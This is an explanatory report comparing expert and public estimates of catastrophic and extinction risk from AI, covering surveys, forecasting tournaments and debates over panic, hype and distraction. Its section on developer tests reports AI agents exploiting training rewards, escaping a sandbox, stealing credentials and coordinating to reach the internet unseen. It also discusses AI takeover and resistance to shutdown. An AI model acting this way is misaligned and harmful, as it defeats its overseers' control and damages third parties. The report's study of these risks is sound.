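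The survey's age is a bigger problem, because the researchers answered before AI agents could do a day's programming. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". In March 2026 the creator of a bet on the results extended its deadline to wait for publication, according to Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024).

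A much smaller survey gives some idea of what researchers thought after the alarm of September 2026. From 1 to 9 October, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible, and 33% somewhat plausible, that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Only 8% found it not at all plausible. In the long run, 49% expected AI to be good for humanity and 29% expected it to be bad. Because "plausible" is even vaguer than "likely", we can't tell from this survey whether the typical researcher's 5% has changed.

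### How the choice of experts changes the answer

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

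The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The table compares these groups with the AI Impacts respondents and an earlier group of researchers whom Grace and colleagues cite.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
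|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 524 AI researchers, 2019 | "Extremely bad" outcome of AI that surpasses humans | 2% |
| 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome of AI that surpasses humans | 5% |
| 59 safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

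The safety leaders' question was the broadest, since it included disempowerment and did not mention AI. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. But the wording probably explains only part of the gap. People who think a danger is remote rarely spend their careers trying to prevent it, so a meeting of this kind overrepresents worried people. The respondents have also thought about the question for longer than most AI researchers, and their high estimates may partly reflect what they have learned. The survey can't separate these two explanations.

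Nearly three quarters of the leaders wanted more resources to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On balance, they leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing their best-known fear, a takeover by misaligned AI.

The tournament and LEAP give the clearest example of how much estimates depend on which experts are asked, because both used the same threshold of 10% of humanity. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts gave a median chance of 12% for such a catastrophe by 2100. In 2026, after four years of very fast progress, LEAP's experts gave 5%. The estimates more likely differed because the panels contained different kinds of people than because this progress had reassured AI experts. About four in ten of the tournament's experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long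 treated AI as a threat to humanity, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. The superforecasters' median hardly changed, from 2.1% to 2.4%.

Individual experts differ even more than groups do. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero, as Field notes. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is well above the typical expert's, but he also said the risk from today's models remains low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

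### Tools or agents?

Field tried to find out which beliefs explain these differences. He asked AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
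| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Across the whole sample, answers tended to follow the split Field found between people who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

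Academics, engineers and safety researchers were about equally inclined to expect advanced AI to have drives for self-preservation, but they disagreed sharply about whether people could turn it off. Many academics and engineers apparently expect it to resist being turned off but think people could still do it. Safety researchers may therefore differ from the other two groups more about whether humans could stop AI than about whether it would resist. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so this finding is tentative.

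Experts can also hold views that sound contradictory. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least one in five must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could well think it deserves concern and also think that colleagues who say 50% are overstating it.

People's wishes may influence their forecasts too. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about the off switch at 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. People who are eager to build AGI have a motive to believe it is easy to turn off, though that belief is also a good reason to want AGI sooner.

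Field also randomly assigned people to read one of four short texts, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem or a news article that didn't mention extinction. Their opinions barely changed. He suggests that the two outlooks are robust, but with 87 people split among four texts, he could have detected only a large effect.

Some disagreements concern biology and engineering more than the nature of AI. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* describes a dispute over whether AI could wipe out humanity with a virus. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into building and releasing one. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that making a virus fails if a single step is wrong, and that designing drugs would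 be very easy if this weren't so. His objection is strong against an AI that can only suggest a design and weaker against one that can direct years of laboratory work, although work that long would give people more time to notice.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Humanity's survival over the next ten years would not disprove Hubinger's estimate, because he thinks survival is the more likely outcome. But researchers can test some of the claims behind the estimate, including whether AI systems get around the limits people set for them.

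### What developers have seen in tests

Evidence from 2026 makes it harder to regard AI as a tool that only does what people tell it to. In August, Anthropic published an experiment with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its training rewards. Financial Express reports that in later hacking tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to finish its task. This behaviour did not require any hostility to people. But the researchers had designed the training to allow the model to exploit its rewards, and the environment was artificial.

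The Hugging Face break-in was real, and the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that it involved about 700 AI agents. Insider.gr reports that OpenAI and the independent research group METR later described how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet without the knowledge of the researchers running the test.

In 2023, the AI Impacts respondents rated how likely at least some leading AI systems were to have each of 11 traits by 2043. The median researcher thought only one trait, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not. The agents in the break-in gained access that nobody had given them, but they did so to solve a particular problem, which falls short of seeking power in general.

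OpenAI says Astra, the model it released in September, is safer than its predecessors. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, notes it may also be less transparent. If so, its good behaviour in tests is less reassuring, because researchers would have more trouble telling why it behaved well.

### Are the more accurate forecasters less worried?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares the forecasts of 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, so at least one side must be badly wrong.

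So far, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions have answers, which allows a partial check of the forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
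| Average of this and three other AI results | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This counts against the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk to the extent that those estimates assume slow progress. But superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate every technology. Both also did much better than a sample of the educated public, though individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

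Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with how worried people were about humanity's long-term future. Worried people can forecast AI well. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three quarters of the forecasters gave AI more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes, and their median predictions for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate.

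However, predicting a test score is very different from predicting whether AI will kill people. Someone could predict exactly how quickly models will improve and still be wrong about whether governments will restrain them. Waiting won't settle the matter either, because if humanity reaches 2100 safely, that will fit an estimate of 3% almost as well as one of 0.38%.

The next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. In October 2026, 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey said that AGI already existed.

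## How closely do public fears match expert judgement?

The public and AI experts mostly worry about the same harms, and majorities of both fear that the government will regulate AI too little. They disagree most about whether AI will do good. The public also tends to rate human extinction as more likely than experts do, though the gap is far smaller than the best-known figures suggest. Experts, however, give a higher probability to a serious AI disaster well short of extinction.

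### Will AI be good or bad overall?

The clearest comparison comes from two Pew Research Center surveys conducted between August and October 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts. The experts had to live in the United States, have written or presented work for one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, and confirm that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. No reliable figures exist for AI experts as a whole, so Pew did not weight the experts' answers, which describe only the people who replied.

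| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over 20 years | 35% | 15% |
| AI will be good for medical care | 44% | 84% |
| AI will be good for school education | 24% | 61% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 76% |
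| I want more control over AI in my life | 55% | 57% |
| I have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| I have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Although the public scored low on optimism, many of those who don't share the experts' hopes are undecided rather than afraid. A third of the public thought AI would do the country equal amounts of good and harm, and 16% weren't sure.

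The public was most hopeful about medical care, yet experts were still 40 percentage points more likely to expect a benefit. The two groups may have had different things in mind. One expert told interviewers that AI could make breast cancer diagnosis more accurate, whereas many patients worry about losing contact with their doctors. Someone could easily expect AI to bring both changes.

The experts were much more optimistic about AI than the public, but the two groups had similar concerns about regulation. Among the experts, 56% worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much, as did about six in ten members of the public.

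### Do experts see less risk, or care less about it?

Experts might be more positive about AI because they see less danger in it, or because they see the same danger but give it less weight. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) can help distinguish these explanations. It compares the 1,100 Germans from the team's earlier study with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Both groups rated statements from the same list of 71, such as "teaches students" or "destroys humanity". The table gives each group's average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

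| Rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +13 | +25 |
| Risk | +35 | +19 |
| Usefulness | −5 | +15 |
| Overall view, negative to positive | −20 | −4 |

Even the experts' overall view was slightly negative, but many of the statements describe unpleasant developments, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either figure alone.

Brauner and colleagues then calculated how people's ratings of risk and usefulness predicted their overall view:

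- Experts: overall view = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × usefulness
- Public: overall view = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × usefulness

Experts gave usefulness about three times as much weight as risk, while the public gave it only about twice as much. Brauner and colleagues conclude that the public is more sensitive to AI's possible downsides.

The public is gloomier than the experts almost entirely because the two groups differ in how much risk and usefulness they see in AI. The difference between their formulas explains little. Putting the experts' average ratings into the public's formula moves the experts' overall view only from −4 to about 0, and putting the public's ratings into the experts' formula leaves the public's view at −20. This is mildly encouraging, because evidence can change what people believe about a technology more easily than it can change how cautious they are.

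The expert sample is small and informal. The researchers invited about 450 people, partly through their own contacts, and just over half of the 119 they kept described themselves as less than "expert" in AI.

### Why 73% and 5% can't be compared

The Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival, while the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is the share of people who are concerned and the second is an estimate of how likely the outcome is.

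If 100 people all put the risk at 5% and 73 of them find this concerning, a pollster who asks about concern will report 73%, and one who asks for a probability will report a median of 5%. Both figures could therefore come from a group of people who all agree about the risk.

A fair comparison must use the same measure for the public and for experts, either the share of people who hold a view or the probability they assign to an outcome. No one has surveyed AI researchers with Quinnipiac's question, but several other results come closer to a fair comparison.

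| What people said | Public | People with relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (2026) | 41% | 43% of people who have worked in the technology industry |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years (2024) | 35% | 20% of AI experts |
| AI is unlikely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years (2024) | 18% | 46% of AI experts |
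| Median probability of extinction, or for researchers also permanent disempowerment, this century or within 100 years | About 15% | 5% among AI researchers |
| Share who put that probability at 15% or more | About half | At most 41% of AI researchers |

In the YouGov data in the first row, people who have worked in technology were as concerned as everyone else. However, most of them have probably never built an AI system, and the question covers nuclear weapons as well as AI.

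The two rows on major harm come from Pew Research Center, which asked both groups the same question, making their answers easier to compare. The largest difference was in how many people called major harm unlikely, with experts more than twice as likely as the public to do so. However, "major harm" could mean anything from a fatal accident to the end of humanity.

Comparing estimates of the probability of extinction requires combining separate surveys. In a study that Rethink Priorities carried out before its 2023 poll, the median American put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at around 15%, so about half of respondents gave 15% or more. Among the AI researchers who answered a question about the next 100 years, 41% gave at least a 10% chance, so at most 41% gave 15% or more. The public is more pessimistic on this measure, but by roughly 50% to 40%, a much smaller gap than 73 to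 5. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment and few of those who gave at least 10% may have given 15% or more.

The public's 15% is the least reliable number in the table, because people's percentages for rare events depend heavily on how pollsters ask for them, as the study that mentioned lightning strikes showed. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, reports that a Public First poll in Britain put the public's estimate of extinction from AI at 9%. The most common answer in the American study was about 1%, below the median researcher's 5%. So many Americans think AI is very unlikely to end humanity, while many others think the chance is substantial.

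Brauner and colleagues asked experts and the German public how likely AI was to destroy humanity within ten years. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average was −76 and the public's was −20. Careless answers, which pull an average towards zero, may have produced much of this gap. Asked to rate how good or bad the destruction of humanity would be, the public gave it −43 and the experts −81, and it is hard to believe that the public minds extinction only half as much. If carelessness shrank the public's likelihood rating in the same proportion, a true average of −76 would have appeared as about −40. The public's −20 is still higher than that, so the disagreement is probably real but much smaller than it looks.

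Together, these results suggest that the public's typical estimate of extinction risk is higher than the researchers', perhaps two or three times as high. Given how rough the numbers are, the estimates are closer than we would expect from the two groups' difference in overall mood.

### Where experts are more worried than the public

On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance of an AI disaster by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. The question defined a disaster as one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Pew's question on major harm also produced a figure of 35%, but that was the share of people who thought harm very likely.

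Experts are less likely than the public to expect "major harm to humans", yet they give a higher probability to this kind of disaster. Differences in definition probably explain much of this. A power cut caused by faulty AI could do $100 billion in damage and still not be what Pew's respondents imagined when they read "major harm to humans". The experts also came from different panels, and the forecasters answered almost two years later, when AI systems were far more capable. People may also find the less likely disaster easier to imagine because they have seen many films about the end of the world and few about a software error in a water network.

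Similarly, experts were less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs overall, but more likely to expect it to reduce jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%). One expert said that truck drivers will "be gone in 10, 20 years probably". Experts were also more likely to expect fewer jobs for lawyers (38% against 23%), while the public was more likely to expect fewer for teachers (43% against 31%). The groups agreed about cashiers, with 73% of each expecting fewer jobs. Experts may know more about which tasks AI can take over, but they probably know less than drivers do about the parts of the job other than driving.

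In Germany, experts took a more negative view of AI surveillance and discrimination than the public did. They rated AI that supervises people's behaviour in public at −51, compared with −22 among the public. They also thought AI much more likely to favour certain groups of people (+67 against +13). The public had a mildly favourable view of AI that prevents crime, which the experts rated just below zero. People who know how developers collect data and train models may find it easier to see how such systems go wrong.

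### Do both groups worry about the same things?

The two groups agree much more on which risks matter most. Of the American experts, 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, as were 66% of the public. The figure for bias in AI's decisions was 55% in both groups. Half of the public and 61% of the experts expected AI to harm elections, and slightly more than half of each group expected it to harm the news.

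The German results are similar. Of the 71 statements, the public and the experts both rated misuse by criminals as the greatest risk and AI determining warfare as the third greatest. The public ranked AI that supervises private life second, while the experts ranked AI that "knows everything about me" second. Across all statements, the correlation between the two groups' overall views was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell perfectly together.

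The public worries more than experts do about jobs and human contact. In McClain and colleagues' comparison, 56% of the public and 25% of experts were highly concerned about job losses, while 57% of the public and 37% of experts were highly concerned about less connection between people. Some experts do take these worries seriously. Brauner and colleagues cite an American study, based on interviews with 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts, which found AI's inability to reproduce human empathy to be a central obstacle to trust.

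Some expert panels also rate job losses as more serious than others do. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how dangerous AI would be if society took practical steps to reduce the risks. Even then, the panel put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for five of 24 risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The public has some similar concerns. When the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, asked Americans to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI, the most popular ones involved extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. However, given its aim, the institute may have offered respondents a list that favoured such answers.

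Ranking is therefore the test on which the public does best.

### How do they expect the harm to happen?

The public and experts both put human misuse of AI ahead of autonomous AI causing harm. Just over half of the Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous agents harming it. The German experts almost unanimously expected criminals to misuse AI, rating the likelihood at +91, compared with +68 among the public.

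The public and experts disagree much more about what AI itself will be like. The public was more inclined than the experts to think that AI will become conscious or see humans as a threat, although both groups' averages were below zero.

| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts |
|---|---|---|
| has its own consciousness | −11 | −52 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12 | −47 |
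| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +34 | +57 |
| can optimize itself | +45 | +58 |

The difference over control is more convincing than the one over the destruction of humanity, because careless answers can pull an average towards zero but not past it. American experts were similarly sceptical that AI would think for itself. In 2024, 40% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would learn to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of experts thought it unlikely.

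The German experts were, however, more likely than the public to expect AI that improves itself and makes decisions on its own. Like the chess robot, such a system could resist people without being conscious or hostile. Many experts thus expect some of the conditions for losing control of AI but doubt that it will happen, at least within ten years. Many people fear the outcome that safety researchers warn about, but some of them probably picture a machine that becomes conscious and turns against us. Public and expert views of how AI would cause harm match closely for misuse but only weakly for loss of control.

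### Have their views moved in the same direction?

Americans became much more worried about AI in the months after ChatGPT's release. But AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, and their mean estimate fell. ChatGPT may have surprised people more if they hadn't been following the research.

These results measure different things. There is no contrast on extinction, because public concern about it was also about as high in June 2025 as in April 2023.

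Since then, the public has become slightly more negative about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) covers a survey from February 2026. According to Ropek's *Only 16 percent of Americans think AI will have a positive impact* (2026), 16% of respondents expected AI's impact over the next 20 years to be positive and around 40% expected it to be negative. In 2024 the figures were 17% and 35%, but that question asked about the impact on the United States rather than on society, which could account for a change this small.

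We can't tell whether experts have moved the same way, because no equally recent survey has put the 2024 questions to a similar group. The experts' 2024 answers also predate the Hugging Face break-in and most of the progress in AI agents. If experts have become more worried since, the gap in mood could be much narrower now than in 2024.

### Are experts the right yardstick?

Disagreement with experts is evidence against the public's view only if the experts are more likely to be right, and there are several reasons to doubt that they always are.

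Measures of expert opinion depend on which experts answer. Among the American experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. The overall figure was 56%, so about three quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, so the imbalance explains only a small part of the gap with the public's 17%. Even the female experts were more positive than men in the general public, of whom 22% expected a positive impact.

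Financial interest might matter more, since people who work on AI have reason to believe it will be good for the world. But 63% of experts in private companies were positive about AI, compared with 55% of those at universities, a much smaller gap than we would expect if money explained most of their optimism. The groups differed much more over the companies themselves. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. Working for a company may make people loyal to it, or show them safeguards that outsiders don't see.

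University researchers can benefit from AI too, through grants, consulting and better job offers. Three quarters of all the experts expected AI to benefit them personally. They may be right about that but still misjudge how much it will benefit other workers, such as cashiers.

Interests can also make experts more pessimistic. People who study AI safety have built careers on the belief that the danger is serious. PauseAI's list includes a survey of such researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems failing to do what their operators intended was 30%. The public appears less worried about extinction than these researchers.

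Most AI experts also know only one part of the subject well. Someone who designs image-recognition software has no special knowledge of labour markets, classrooms or how governments behave in a crisis, yet surveys ask about all of these. Brauner and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts' forecasts tend to be only slightly more accurate than other people's. Specialists are most useful on narrower questions, such as whether a safeguard can stop a model from reaching the internet.

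The way a question is asked affects experts' answers as much as the public's. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that approached more than 4,000 AI researchers and suggests that they are not concerned. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, nearly half gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The samples may differ, but a researcher could also give a 10% chance of disaster by 2100 without being particularly concerned about it today. Someone could therefore cite one survey to argue that public fears match expert judgement and another to argue that they don't.

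Many of the public's fears are partly about values. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares the public with people who work on AI, distinguishes subjective questions from concerns that researchers can check against evidence, such as AI's effect on employment. A specialist can say how often an AI system misreads a scan, but has no more authority than the patient on whether a person should deliver bad news. Patients and pupils may value human connection more than the people who build AI do, or expect to lose more of it, so the public's greater concern about losing it may not be an error.

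## Are the fears a panic, a product of hype, or a sound response to risk?

We can't judge how dangerous AI is from the fact that people have panicked over harmless technologies before, or from the possibility that AI companies may gain from alarm about their own products. The best argument for the fear is that even a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe deserves great concern, which is right as long as the chance isn't minuscule. Some researchers argue that people and organisations will adopt AI slowly enough to adapt to it, which would make a sudden catastrophe less likely.

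### Is this another technology panic?

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared them to chronic alcoholics. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben notes that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play.

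Orben describes a four-stage cycle. People start to worry about a new technology, often because they believe that it will change society and that nobody can control it. Politicians take up the worry, which makes them look like champions of children, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory left over from the previous technology, so they start almost from scratch. Before they learn anything useful, people begin to worry about a newer technology instead. In 1954, for example, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment and helped to bring about laws restricting them. Teenagers were still aggressive afterwards, and people now blame video games for it.

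Commentators often use this history to reassure people. *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from the American think tank ITIF, blames "generations of fear mongers". *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some ethical worries about AI may fade as people get used to it, as privacy worries did after the first portable cameras. There is some evidence that people fear unfamiliar technology. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe it corrupts the young.

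But some past warnings were right. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and other scientists warned that lead in petrol would poison the public, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. The Mint column *Why fears over an AI apocalypse could do India good* recalls critics who complained that the telegraph was "too fast for the truth", but also includes the atomic bomb, which was as dangerous as people feared. It adds that the Luddites, workers who resisted machinery in the Industrial Revolution, were right that machines would destroy livelihoods, though machines later created new industries. We tend to remember the panics that now seem funny, so those panics are a poor sample of past warnings.

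Orben complains that research is too slow to find out whether new technologies are safe. She quotes the technology scholar David Collingridge, who warned that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, controlling it has become "very difficult, expensive and slow". In a later statement from the University of Cambridge, she called for a better system of research before AI exposes society to further risks.

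Her examples are mostly about children and their leisure, so they are a good reason for caution about claims that chatbots are ruining a generation, but they have little to do with human extinction. People who spread moral panics usually think that others are in danger, such as children or immigrants, whereas AI researchers who fear extinction also fear for themselves.

The history of false alarms doesn't show that the risk is zero either. If only one in 20 past alarms about technology had been right, a new alarm would start with a 5% chance of being right, the same as the median AI researcher's estimate of an extremely bad outcome. Every past warning that humanity was about to die out was false, but this is no evidence against a new one, because nobody would be here to check if one had been right.

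Sceptics therefore need reasons specific to AI, and some offer them. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two longtime critics of environmental doom predictions, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was less mysterious than it sounded, because training had rewarded undetected cheating and OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards. The writers see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products on sale with reasonable protections. These points are fair, but the break-in damaged a real company outside the test, and the article attributes the models' cheating to much the same process that safety researchers worry about.

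The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted predictions of an AI catastrophe since at least 2018. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) criticises "AI 2027", a forecast with one ending in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. One of its writers, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In an earlier letter to Alexander, Pinker argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow until a machine knows everything. He argued that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments.

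Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that Pinker has been making similar objections since 2019 while AI kept improving. In 2022 the two argued over models that couldn't add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about how fluids move. Alexander compares intelligence to size, which isn't a single quantity either, though a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. He is convincing that machines can become smarter than people overall, but less so on experiments, since a brilliant machine may still have to wait weeks for cells to grow in a dish.

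### Do AI companies stir up fear for their own benefit?

Companies could benefit from fear of AI in several ways. A product that might end the world sounds very powerful, which may attract investors. Strict rules can cost a start-up more than they cost a company with hundreds of lawyers. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. Flux suggests that companies also have a motive to warn about hypothetical threats because doing so costs them much less than fixing the harm their products already do.

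Events in September 2026 gave new support to this suspicion. When Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Four days later, according to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and his rivals Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea. Breakthrough Journal mentions a theory that the companies wanted an excuse to spend less on a race that nobody can win. Anthropic also had money at stake because it sold shares to the public that autumn, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*.

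These theories are too flexible to be very convincing. They can explain a company's warning that AI is dangerous as a way to advertise its power or limit spending, and a claim that AI is safe as a way to protect sales. Because self-interest could explain either statement, the one the companies actually made is little evidence of their motives.

People without such interests have given the same warnings. In the 1960s, long before any AI company could profit from it, Wiener and Good warned about machines that people can't control. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Coxon gave up his unvested shares. Many academics in the AI Impacts survey gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Few of these people have nothing at stake, since safety researchers have careers to protect and Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But Christiano's warning seems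 unlikely to promote OpenAI. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) wants companies to slow down now and says the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if they built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

Even if the suspicion is correct, it doesn't show that AI is safe. If a company would warn of catastrophe whether or not AI was dangerous, its warning is worthless as evidence and we should ignore it. We would still have to judge the danger from other evidence, such as tests and incidents. Samrat X and Sharma likewise say that AI bosses may be trying to fool us and that AI may also kill us.

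In a more extreme version of the argument, AI's abilities are themselves marketing. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects examples from left-wing writers, including the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Language models do produce text by predicting what comes next, but this doesn't limit what the text can contain. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, Common Dreams reported.

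Critics make a stronger case when they question the probability estimates. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% sounds scientific although no data support it. Even Hinton said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. But the lack of good data also means we can't be confident in a low estimate such as 0.01%.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

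In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The worry is that fear of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming, for example through biased decisions or fake pornographic images. A committee of Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, argues that wealthy people in the global North worry about future suffering while ignoring the suffering of people in poorer countries.

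Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks makes people less concerned about the harms AI is causing now. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

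If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should give these harms lower ratings than the control group does. The table shows how the ratings differed.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
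| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because someone who tests dozens of hypotheses will find some differences by luck. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the headlines increased people's worry about existential harm and did not reduce their worry about immediate harm.

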